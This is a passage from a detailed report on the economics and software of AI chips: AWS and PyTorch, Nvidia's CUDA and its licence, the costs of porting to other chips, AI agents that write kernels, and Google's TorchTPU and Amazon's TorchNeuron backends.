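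Amazon thus depended on software from both Meta and Google. Developers often had to mark where each graph ended, and a change in the size of the data could force a slow recompilation. Amazon has since written a more direct route, TorchNeuron. *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon opened it to all developers in October 2026. If MXNet had become the standard, Amazon could have designed the framework and the chip together, as Google did with JAX and TPUs. That might have saved it years of work, though Google's experience suggests that customers would still have asked for PyTorch.

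Anthropic still became Trainium's largest customer. Amazon had invested \$8 billion in the company by the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers wrote some of their own kernels for the chips, which few customers could do. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than \$100 billion on AWS over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest another \$5 billion immediately and up to \$20 billion later.

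OpenAI made similar deals with Amazon. In November 2025 it agreed to buy \$38 billion of computing on Nvidia GPUs from AWS. Three months later it added \$100 billion over eight years and agreed to use Trainium, while Amazon promised to invest up to \$50 billion in OpenAI.

In February 2026 Amazon said that its Trainium AI chips and Graviton processors were together bringing in more than \$10 billion a year. Amazon didn't give a separate figure for Trainium, and Graviton is a general-purpose processor. AWS had revenue of about \$129 billion in 2025, so most of its business still didn't depend on Amazon's AI chips.

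### How a cloud company earns from someone else's framework

AWS charges for the machine, not for PyTorch or the prepared image. The image saves customers from finding compatible versions of PyTorch, Nvidia's drivers and CUDA, which makes it easier to start renting machines.

AWS decides which framework versions to maintain. Its 2016 image included six frameworks, but around the start of 2026, AWS's *DLAMI Support Policy Table* listed supported versions only of PyTorch. Another set of images also included TensorFlow, according to AWS's *Framework Support Policy*. AWS generally patches each new version for a year. PyTorch's licence lets anyone use an old version forever, but a customer who wants security fixes after that year has to upgrade or build an image.

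Amazon makes more money from PyTorch when customers use SageMaker, its managed training service, than when they rent the same machines directly. The customer supplies a PyTorch program and data, and AWS starts the machines, runs the program, saves the model and shuts the machines down. For years AWS has charged about 23 cents an hour for one common type of machine through SageMaker and 19.2 cents for the same machine directly, a difference of 20%. SageMaker can still be a good deal for a small company, because an engineer who forgets to turn off an expensive GPU machine over a weekend may waste much more than the extra charge.

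Cloud companies also give start-ups free credits to spend on computing. The credits cost the cloud company less than their face value, especially if some machines would otherwise sit idle. A start-up that builds its data storage, security settings and monitoring around AWS while using credits may find it easier to stay than to switch when the credits run out.

Customers who leave AWS may also have to pay to move their data. AWS's standard US prices start at 9 cents a gigabyte for data sent to the internet and fall for larger amounts, so moving 100 terabytes costs about \$8,000. Since 2024, AWS has offered to waive these charges for customers who leave altogether. The charges are small compared with the cost of training a large model, but they can add up for a company that keeps its data on AWS and regularly sends it to cheaper GPUs elsewhere.

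Investing in AI labs is the most conspicuous way to secure demand. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, notes that Microsoft provided part of its OpenAI investment as cloud credits, and describes cloud companies as getting their money back when start-ups spend it on computing. That is true of the credits, but they account for only part of Microsoft's business with OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about \$13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another \$250 billion of Azure services. Even if OpenAI spent Microsoft's entire investment on Azure, nearly all of the \$250 billion would have to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

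### Do the clouds control AI without owning it?

Common Wealth argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use investments to learn about start-ups' work and influence their research, and that they own the computers the start-ups need to operate. It calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" and says that start-ups on the big clouds can't leave them. The three companies had 65% of the world cloud market in 2023. Synergy Research Group estimated their shares in the third quarter of 2025 at 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google, a combined 62%.

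Some of the evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Common Wealth maps which investors appear most often among the top five in each AI start-up and infers that large technology companies control most of these start-ups. But a top-five investor cannot necessarily decide what a start-up does. Common Wealth also finds that the three cloud companies provided two-thirds, or \$18 billion, of the \$27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Microsoft's \$10 billion commitment to OpenAI probably accounts for more than half of that \$18 billion, so the figure is little evidence about ordinary start-ups.

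OpenAI's history supports the argument only partly. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Microsoft's offer had a real influence on the outcome, but the employees' willingness to leave mattered at least as much. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI signed its first big contract with Amazon a few days later.

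Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had \$625 billion in signed contracts for future business, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. Microsoft would find it very hard to replace OpenAI as a customer.

A company with ten employees has much less bargaining power, but PyTorch gives it some protection. The company can move from AWS to Azure without rewriting its model if its program uses ordinary PyTorch and runs on Nvidia's GPUs, because neither cloud controls the framework. It loses much of that freedom if it writes kernels for Trainium or builds its business around services that only AWS sells. It also can't move if the other clouds have no GPUs to spare, and in a shortage they are likely to serve Anthropic and OpenAI first.

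## Nvidia's CUDA and the cost of changing chips

PyTorch's licence lets a company move its model from one cloud to another, but most of the GPUs in those clouds come from Nvidia, and PyTorch runs on them through software that Nvidia owns. A company that wants to buy other chips has to replace this software and still get enough speed to make the move worthwhile. That used to take skilled engineers many months, though AI systems can now do part of the work in days.

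### How PyTorch came to depend on CUDA

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006. Until then, scientists who wanted to run a physics calculation on a graphics card usually had to write it as commands for drawing pictures. CUDA let them write it in a language close to C. Peddie (2026) recalls in *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* that three researchers at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train AlexNet on two Nvidia GPUs. AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and GPUs soon became the usual hardware for neural networks.

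In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a free, closed-source library of neural-network kernels. Framework developers could call cuDNN instead of tuning their own kernels for each new GPU. Torch supported it, and PyTorch inherited much of Torch's GPU code. PyTorch still calls cuDNN for many image operations on Nvidia's chips, and it also calls cuBLAS.

Nvidia also keeps improving these kernels after it sells the chips, on a scale that a volunteer project could hardly match. According to Computer Weekly, thousands of Nvidia's software and kernel engineers report to the team that builds the hardware, and they continue to work with customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

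PyTorch users become more dependent on CUDA when researchers write custom kernels in it. The program vLLM, for example, stores intermediate results for each user's text in small blocks scattered around the GPU's memory. No standard library could read these blocks efficiently, so vLLM's developers wrote CUDA kernels to do it. As a result, a developer's Python code may depend on CUDA through a package it loads, even if the code never mentions a chip.

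One missing kernel can prevent a model from running on a chip, even if the operation it performs is trivial. Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes advertising models that use more than 200 different operations just to prepare their data. If Meta's own MTIA chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate machines. The extra network traffic adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100.

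### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Anyone can download CUDA for free, but its licence is much more restrictive than PyTorch's. Nvidia's *EULA* (2026) lets developers use the toolkit to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs" and forbids them to decompile it. Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who takes part in legal proceedings against it over the software.

Another clause bars users from decompiling or disassembling programs built with CUDA in order to translate them for another company's chips. This matters for tools such as ZLUDA, which lets a finished CUDA program run on a different GPU without changes to its source code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause came with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. It suggests that Nvidia was aiming at ZLUDA, which Intel and AMD had both been involved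 in, and at some Chinese GPU makers.

Under the licence, developers still own the applications they write, so they can rewrite their source code for another chip. AMD offers tools that convert much of it automatically. This works well for PyTorch, whose source code is public, but it doesn't help a laboratory that bought a CUDA program without the source code from a supplier that has since closed.

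Nobody seems to have tested the translation clause in court. It may be weaker in the European Union, where the law protects some decompiling that developers need to make programs work together.

### Nvidia's share and its 11 million developers

Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA* (2026) shows that the company celebrated 6 million CUDA developers at its conference in March 2026. In November it counted more than 11 million, along with over 1,000 libraries, according to Peddie. The number of CUDA programmers is unlikely to have almost doubled in eight months, so Nvidia probably changed whom it counts. The new total may include many people who use PyTorch on its GPUs but have never written a CUDA kernel.

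Nvidia's market share also depends on how it is counted. Analysts have often put it at 80% or more of AI-chip revenue, but this measure leaves out most of the TPUs Google makes for its own use. Nvidia (2026) reported total revenue of \$68.1 billion for the quarter ending January 25, 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. AMD's data-centre business, which includes ordinary processors, took in \$5.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

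Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance spreading beyond training and further into inference, the running of trained models. Customers should find it easiest to change chips for inference, because it needs fewer kernels than training and doesn't require calculating derivatives.

These sales don't show how much CUDA contributes to Nvidia's success, because the company's chips are also fast and available from every large cloud provider. Amazon's internal documents are better evidence, because Amazon has a strong incentive to find out why customers avoid its own chips. The documents called CUDA a major obstacle to the adoption of Trainium, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), which summarised reports by Business Insider.

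### Moving PyTorch functions to a TPU in 2023

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well frameworks worked when developers changed chips. They ranked every function in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX by how often programmers called it in a collection of public Python files. From each framework they took the 20 most popular functions and five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX.

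The researchers took tests from the frameworks' own test suites where possible and changed them so that each function ran entirely on the chip being tested. They mainly compared Nvidia's T4, a fairly cheap GPU, with Google's third-generation TPU. A function counted as a partial failure if it passed only some of its tests.

| Framework | GPU: partial failure | GPU: complete failure | TPU: partial failure | TPU: complete failure |
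|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 28 of the 63 PyTorch functions failed at least partially. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, with a failure rate of 46% among the top 20. Functions often failed because nobody had written a kernel for the operation, or because the TPU didn't support the type of number in the test. About a fifth of the PyTorch and TensorFlow failures on TPUs were due to the lower precision of the TPU's arithmetic, which might not matter when someone trains a real model.

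Mince and colleagues then compared the speed of functions that worked on both chips. All 43 of the PyTorch functions were slower on the TPU, and 35 of them were more than ten times slower. Sorting a list with `torch.argsort` took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. With JAX, 56 of 61 functions were faster on the TPU. Google had designed JAX around XLA, whereas PyTorch used XLA through an add-on.

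The measured slowdowns are larger than a company would have experienced. Each test was very short, so moving data to the TPU and compiling the function could take far longer than the calculation itself. In a long training run, compilation takes up much less of the time. The failures are harder to dismiss, because a single missing operation can stop a program.

The experiment used PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022. PyTorch 2.0 can rewrite its roughly 2,000 operations as combinations of about 250 basic ones, so a chip maker has fewer to support. Google and Amazon have also written new backends, TorchTPU and TorchNeuron. The 44% failure rate therefore can't be used to judge how PyTorch runs on a TPU today, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the new backends.

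### When a cheaper chip saves money

Suppose a company spends $C$ dollars a year on computing. Another chip costs less per hour by a fraction $d$, but it does only a fraction $r$ of the work that the old chip did in an hour. The company therefore needs $1/r$ hours on the new chip for every hour on the old one, and the same work costs $C(1-d)/r$. If moving the software costs $P$, switching pays for itself within a year when

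$$C\left(1 - \frac{1-d}{r}\right) > P.$$

As an illustrative example, take a 30% discount, 90% of the old performance and a porting cost of \$5 million.

| Yearly spending | Performance kept | Yearly saving | After paying for the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 million | 90% | \$22.2 million | \$17.2 million gained |
| \$1 million | 90% | \$0.22 million | \$4.78 million lost |
| Any amount | 70% | Nothing | \$5 million lost |

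At 90% performance, a company has to spend more than \$22.5 million a year on computing to recover the \$5 million porting cost within a year. If better tools reduced that cost to \$500,000, the threshold would fall to \$2.25 million. If the new kernels reach only 70% performance, the discount only offsets the lost speed, so the company saves nothing even if porting is free.

A company that keeps the new chips for several years has longer to recover the cost of switching, but it may have less time than it hopes. Meta's team writes in *KernelEvolve* that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimisations obsolete, so engineers have to redesign their kernels.

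### Anthropic's three kinds of chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If it spent \$10 billion a year on computing, with the same discount and performance as above, it would save \$2.2 billion and could afford to spend a hundred times as much on porting as the company in the example.

Anthropic may have reasons besides price for running Claude on three platforms. Google and Amazon are large investors in the company, and a single supplier may not be able to provide all the chips it needs. But maintaining Claude on all three would make little sense if two of them were much more expensive for the same work.

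Keeping several platforms working also takes continuing work, as Anthropic found in August and September 2025, when three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced one of them to the XLA compiler for TPUs.

The fault affected how Claude chose its next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every token a probability, and the program picks from the most likely ones. Finding these exactly takes time, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method on TPUs. On August 25 it deployed a change to this step that triggered a hidden bug in the compiler. The approximate method then sometimes returned the wrong tokens, but only with certain models and when the chip processed certain numbers of requests together.

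The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic undid its change, worked with Google's compiler developers on a fix, and switched to the exact method, though it was slightly less efficient. Outsiders couldn't read the code for the TPU part of XLA at the time, so a smaller customer might have struggled even to prove that the compiler was at fault.

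The other two faults were simpler. At the worst point, Anthropic sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server, according to InfoQ (2025). A wrong setting on TPU servers also put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A company with only one kind of chip can make mistakes like these too, but Anthropic said each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' reports confusing.

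The formula leaves out this extra work. If testing and repairs on a second kind of chip cost $M$ a year, the annual saving falls by $M$. With a 30% discount and 90% performance, a company that spends \$30 million a year saves \$6.7 million, which is more than the \$5 million cost of the port. If $M$ is \$2 million, the saving drops to \$4.7 million and the company no longer recovers that cost in the first year. The same \$2 million would make little difference to Anthropic's saving.

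Anthropic is now adding a fourth kind of chip. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) treats the companies' partnership as part of AMD's challenge to CUDA.

### Triton and ROCm as ways around CUDA

OpenAI's Triton language lets a developer write one kernel for several kinds of chips. In CUDA, a developer writes instructions for a single thread, one of thousands that run side by side on the GPU, and has to plan how the threads share the chip's small, fast memory. In Triton, the developer writes instructions for a whole block of numbers, and the compiler does most of that planning.

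The core of a Triton kernel that replaces every negative number in a list with zero looks roughly like this:

```
i = program_id(0) * 256 + arange(0, 256)
x = load(X + i)
store(Y + i, maximum(x, 0))
```

The GPU runs many copies of this program. The first handles numbers 0 to 255, the second 256 to 511, and so on. The code contains no references to threads or Nvidia. The compiler first translates it into a form independent of the chip and then into instructions for an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU or, at Meta, an MTIA chip. Meta had more than 8,000 Triton kernels when its team wrote *KernelEvolve*, and they had come to outnumber its CUDA kernels.

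A Triton kernel that works on several chips isn't necessarily fast on all of them. A block of 256 numbers may suit one GPU and leave much of another idle, because chips differ in how much fast memory they have and how they move data into it. Developers can have Triton try several block sizes, but some kernels need a different design for each chip. Triton also can't replace some parts of CUDA, such as Nvidia's tools for finding errors and measuring performance.

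AMD's ROCm is a more direct replacement for CUDA. It includes a compiler, mostly open kernel libraries and HIP, a programming language so similar to CUDA that tools can translate much CUDA code line by line. PyTorch uses the same `torch.cuda` commands on AMD's GPUs, so many Python programs run on them without changes.

The performance gap has narrowed on some important tasks. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, AMD's MI355X came within about 5% to 6% of Nvidia's B200 on two language-model tasks, according to Peddie. If both systems used the same number of chips, $r$ was about 0.95, and any discount over roughly 5% would save money before porting costs. But companies tune their benchmark entries, and a customer with an unusual model may get much lower performance. Peddie also cites commentary on the results, according to which Nvidia is ahead in software and in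 very large groups of chips.

Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more, because most of them use ready-made programs for running models and never touch CUDA (ifeng Tech, 2026). Dieckmann has a commercial interest in saying this, and customers who still find CUDA a serious obstacle may never meet with AMD. His explanation is sound for a company that runs a popular model with vLLM, but less so for a research group with a hundred CUDA kernels of its own.

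### AI systems that write kernels

Dieckmann also said that AI agents had begun in 2026 to help customers tune their software for AMD's chips. An agent can write a kernel, test it, measure its speed and try again without waiting for an engineer.

Meta's KernelEvolve works in this way, searching through many versions of a kernel and improving the promising ones. The training data of public AI models had contained no code for MTIA, so Meta's team gave the system a library of information about the chip. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one kind of chip, and KernelEvolve reduced this to hours. It produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of chips, 480 in all. The best of its kernels for Meta's products ran 17 times as fast as the PyTorch version, but this speedup was not typical.

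Anthropic reported an even larger time saving. Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X, while such work had previously taken up to 12 months, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026). The figures come from a slide Anthropic showed investors before its stock-market listing (Sina, 2026). Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads the user's text. Writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so it needs different kernels.

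Other tests show that speed is harder to achieve than correctness. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing Triton kernels for 210 operations on an Nvidia GPU. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, got 87% of them right. On 50 operations from Nvidia's cuBLAS library, it got 94% right, but its kernels ran at only about half the speed of Nvidia's own. A system designed for writing kernels, using another model, reached three-quarters of cuBLAS's speed but got fewer of those operations right.

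Zang and colleagues also tested AI systems on 110 PyTorch operations across six kinds of chips, including three from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. One specialised system fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar's chip, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got between 83% and 96% correct on all six. This suggests that weak results on unfamiliar chips depend a good deal on the AI system used. But on one unnamed chip, Claude Code's correct kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones.

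Claude Code needed up to about twice as many tokens and twice as much time on the other five chips as on Nvidia's. On the most demanding of them, it took 18 hours to complete all 110 operations, compared with nine on Nvidia's. The extra time is still far less than the weeks an expert can spend on a single kernel.

Even on Nvidia's chips, AI-written kernels did not always improve on PyTorch. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues retested seven models with stricter checks for errors and let PyTorch use a faster number format that the standard test had left turned off. Kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had appeared to beat PyTorch by 43% on average, but in the retest they ran at 88% of PyTorch's speed. None of the seven models wrote kernels that were faster than PyTorch on average at any difficulty level.

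These results are compatible with Meta's. PyTorch and cuBLAS are hardest to beat on common operations, which Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. Engineers had never tuned many of Meta's unusual data operations as heavily, especially on MTIA. Both benchmarks used models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced with stronger ones, so AI systems can probably write faster kernels now than they did in these tests.

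In the switching formula, AI agents have so far reduced $P$ more reliably than they have raised $r$. This helps a company whose model needs many simple kernels that don't exist yet on the new chip, but it does less for a company that spends most of its computing time on large matrix multiplications, where the new chip's own library has to compete with cuBLAS. Nvidia vice president Ankit Patel told Business Insider that Nvidia also uses AI agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely, so its own kernels may keep improving.

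## TorchTPU and TorchNeuron: running PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips

In October 2026 Amazon and Google each released an open-source backend that runs ordinary PyTorch code on the company's own chips. Amazon's TorchNeuron is for Trainium chips, and Google's TorchTPU, which it developed with Meta, is for TPUs. A developer can now try either chip by changing a few lines of a program written for Nvidia's GPUs, but making the program fast can still take specialists months for a large model.

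### Why PyTorch/XLA fell short

Google's first attempt, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. When a program multiplied two matrices, PyTorch/XLA added the operation to a graph and returned a "lazy tensor", a stand-in for the result. XLA compiled and ran the graph only when the program needed an actual number, for example to print the loss, or reached a command that marked the end of a training step.

The change to the code could look small. *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs*, a set of slides for a PyTorch conference by van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), shows a training program for Nvidia's GPUs next to its PyTorch/XLA version. The PyTorch/XLA version names a different device and adds `torch_xla.mark_step()` at the end of each step. But developers had to understand what that line did, because without it the graph could keep growing from one step to the next. Printing a number in the middle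 of a step also cut the graph in two.

The PyTorch/XLA documentation lists several problems with this design. Developers struggled to tell when a program was recording and when it was calculating. Any change to the graph, even one caused by code that only prepared the data, made XLA recompile the whole graph, and the cause was hard to find. PyTorch/XLA later gained an experimental eager mode, but by then developers had been using the original mode for years.

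It also required every chip to run exactly the same program. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that PyTorch programs often break this rule because one process does a little extra work, such as writing a log. Developers had to find and remove these differences before they could train on TPUs.

Google then tried TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had used PyTorch/XLA for their first TPU version and switched to TorchAX so they could use Google's well-tested JAX kernels. They had to repackage the model's weights and its stored results from earlier text in a form that JAX could track, and they couldn't use PyTorch's own compiler. Amazon had built its 2022 software for Trainium on PyTorch/XLA, and its customers had many of the same problems.

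### How a new chip attaches to PyTorch

PyTorch reserves a place, called PrivateUse1, for chips that its own code doesn't cover. A chip maker writes a separate package that registers the chip there and gives it a readable name, such as `tpu` or `neuron`. PyTorch then treats the chip as a device, as it does an Nvidia GPU. The chip maker can keep the package in its own repository and doesn't need PyTorch's maintainers to approve it.

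The package also has to supply the operations in ATen, PyTorch's core library, which is harder than registering the name. PyTorch's dispatcher checks which device holds the data and sends each operation to that device's backend. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron both translate operations into StableHLO, the standard format that XLA reads. StableHLO has only about 110 operations, so one PyTorch operation often becomes several. TorchTPU covered about 450 ATen operations when it came out, according to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), the joint team's post on PyTorch's blog.

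The backend must also support `torch.compile`, PyTorch's command for compiling a model, and the commands that let chips exchange results. Libraries for training on many chips use those commands, so they should work on a new chip without a special version.

Some programs don't need any changes because they use PyTorch's `torch.accelerator` commands, which work with whatever AI chip the machine has. Most existing code names `cuda` directly, though, because Nvidia's GPUs were the only AI chips its developers used.

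### One training step on a TPU or a Trainium chip

Suppose a developer wants to train the small layer `nn.Linear(32, 10)` on 64 examples at a time. The first line below would end in `.to("cuda")` for an Nvidia GPU and `.to("neuron")` for Trainium.

```
model = nn.Linear(32, 10).to("tpu")
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters())

for x, target in data:
    x, target = x.to("tpu"), target.to("tpu")
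    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_function(model(x), target)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The first line copies the weights to the TPU's memory. When the program reaches `model(x)`, the dispatcher passes the multiplication to TorchTPU because both tables are on the TPU. TorchTPU translates it into StableHLO, XLA compiles it for tables of exactly this size, and the chip runs it. On Trainium, Amazon's Neuron compiler handles the compilation. In both cases, Python moves on to the next line while the chip is still working.

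`loss.backward()` sends the multiplications that calculate the derivatives along the same route, and `optimizer.step()` changes the weights. The first training step is slow because the compiler has to process every operation. After that, the backend reuses the compiled programs from a cache. If the last group has only 40 examples, the tables have a new size and the compiler has to run again. Google's engineers are trying to reduce this recompilation.

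Running every operation separately wastes time, so both teams added a faster version of eager execution. TorchTPU can hold back several operations and merge them before sending them to the chip. TorchNeuron does something similar with operations waiting in its queue, though developers have to turn this on. If the program prints a number halfway through, the backend has to finish the operations that produce it first. Merging operations this way is closer to PyTorch/XLA's old method than the word "eager" suggests, but developers no longer have to mark where a graph ends.

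Developers use `torch.compile` to get full speed. PyTorch captures the model as a graph, and the backend passes it to XLA or to Amazon's compiler. Neither backend uses PyTorch's usual compiler, which often writes kernels in Triton. Basile and colleagues chose XLA because Google had long used it on TPUs and because it can schedule calculations while chips are exchanging data.

When code runs on several TPUs, one process might calculate a number for its log while the others don't. If the merged programs then differ in a part where the chips communicate, the chips can wait for each other forever. TorchTPU avoids this by putting each exchange of data in a separate small program. The developer can keep the log, but TorchTPU has fewer operations to merge.

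### What the TorchTPU team measured

Google began work on TorchTPU in mid-2025. By April 2026, the team could compare its ways of running a model. The table shows how many seconds each one took.

| Test | One operation at a time | Merged automatically | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training step, 1 TPU | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, answering only, 1 TPU | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
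| Llama 3.2 1B, training step, 1 TPU | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training step, 8 TPUs | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Compiling made the small Gemma model almost 14 times as fast as running one operation at a time. The gain for Llama was much smaller, and on eight TPUs compiling was no faster than automatic merging. The two Llama training rows may use different amounts of data, so they don't show that adding TPUs slowed training. Basile and colleagues write that merging "consistently" improves performance by 50% to over 100%. The third row shows a gain of about 43%, but rounding could explain the difference.

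The team also tested 4,315 models from Hugging Face. In April, 2,968 of them (69%) ran on both an ordinary processor and a TPU. Another 289 needed operations that TorchTPU didn't have yet, and 19 hit bugs. The rest failed because of problems with the script, the system or the model itself. Excluding that last group, about 91% worked. Only 14 operations were missing, so a few weeks of work on the right kernels could make hundreds more models run.

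By October the team had "validated out-of-box execution" on Hugging Face's 5,000 most downloaded models. This is strong evidence that common models will start on a TPU, but the phrase doesn't give a success rate or a speed. Being able to start is still an improvement on the failures Mince and colleagues found in 2023.

Google has also published figures for large-scale training, summarised in 智东西's Chinese news report *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). In training Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model, TorchTPU used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. Speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192 Ironwood TPUs. These are good results for new software, but Google chose the model and didn't compare the figures with a GPU's.

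Google also reports that the Indian company Zenteiq.ai increased its output on 1,000 TPUs from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens a day. The company used software that assigns each request to a machine. Zenteiq.ai was using TPUs before and after the change, so the result can't show what a company would gain by leaving Nvidia.

### An outside test against Nvidia

The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis tested TorchTPU in September 2026, before its public release. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs by running Qwen3.5 397B, a much larger model, with vLLM.

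| Speed for each user | Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second | Cost per million tokens | \$0.181 | \$0.222 | \$0.276 |
| 20 tokens a second | Tokens a second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |

At the slower speed, Ironwood produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 but only 5% more per chip, so most of its advantage came from price. The figures imply that Ironwood costs about 30% less per hour. At 100 tokens a second, it would then do roughly 86% of the B200's work for about 70% of the price, saving a company 19% overall. If porting costs \$5 million, as in the earlier switching example, the company would have to spend about \$26 million a year on computing to recover that in the first year.

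These savings depend on SemiAnalysis's own estimates of chip costs. In the slower-speed test, users also waited an average of 5.41 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300.

The comparison left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Its GPUs can work with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't do directly, and they still lead when customers accept the slight loss of quality. They also do better when one group of chips processes the users' text and another generates the answers. There, Nvidia's large GB300 systems gave about 30% more performance per dollar at moderate response times. Google uses this technique for Gemini but hadn't finished a version for outside customers.

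The test shows that a well-tuned PyTorch model can be cheaper to run on a TPU. It covered one model, on which engineers had spent hundreds of hours, and didn't cover training. There seems to be no comparable outside test of TorchNeuron yet.

### The limits of the first versions

TorchTPU came out as version 0.2.0, according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026). Its developers say it is still in active development, although some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it for their products.

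Amazon first offered TorchNeuron to selected customers in December 2025, and the October release is still a public beta. It runs on Trainium2 and Trainium3, but not on the first Trainium or on Inferentia, Amazon's older line of chips for running models. Customers with those chips have to stay on the earlier software.

AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* says that when the backend lacks an operation in eager mode, the CPU runs it instead and PyTorch prints a warning. The model still gives an answer, but it may be very slow if data have to move between the CPU and Amazon's chip thousands of times. In compiled mode, the program normally stops with an error.

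TorchNeuron also does 64-bit floating-point arithmetic in 32 bits. This rarely matters for language models, which use less precise numbers anyway. In scientific programs it can cause errors without warning, because 32-bit floating point rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216.

### What changing the device leaves behind

Developers have to rewrite CUDA kernels to run them on Google's or Amazon's chips, because changing `cuda` to `tpu` doesn't convert them. They usually use Google's kernel language, Pallas, or Amazon's equivalent, NKI. To train with an NKI kernel, they also have to write the code that calculates its derivatives.

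Triton doesn't solve this problem for TPUs, because TorchTPU doesn't use it. Meta's thousands of Triton kernels would need separate versions for TPUs. Helion, the kernel language that the PyTorch Foundation took on in 2026, is more promising. A developer can write one Helion kernel and have it translated into Pallas for a TPU, though the kernel may still need tuning for each chip.

Many models also have dimensions that suit Nvidia's GPUs. Language models use "attention" to decide which earlier words matter for the next one, and they divide this work among parts called heads. The arithmetic grid in an Ironwood TPU is 256 units wide. If each head works with $d$ numbers, and $d$ is no more than 256, the largest share of the grid that attention can use is

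$$\frac{d}{256}.$$

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have $d = 64$, so their attention can use at most 25% of the grid. Llama 3 8B has $d = 128$ and can reach 50%. Nvidia's GPUs divide the work into smaller tiles and lose almost nothing at $d = 64$. Basile and colleagues advise developers to choose a $d$ of 128 or 256. This helps when designing a new model, but changing $d$ in a finished one generally means retraining it.

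Operations whose results vary in size also cause trouble. If a program keeps only the positive numbers in a table, for example, the compiler can't determine in advance how many there will be, so it can't plan the next calculation as precisely.

Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers tuned Qwen3.5 on Ironwood, making it about 3.1 times as fast at writing long answers and 4.7 times as fast at reading long texts. They already had a library of TPU kernels and mainly had to write new ones for the model's unusual parts. A company that stopped after the first working version could have paid several times as much for the same output.

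Ibarra and colleagues estimate that preparing a model takes weeks if its dimensions suit the TPU. Other models need new kernels before they can match a GPU's performance. AI agents can write some of these kernels, and Google has released a preview of agents that help developers port and tune PyTorch models for TPUs.

### Who controls the two backends

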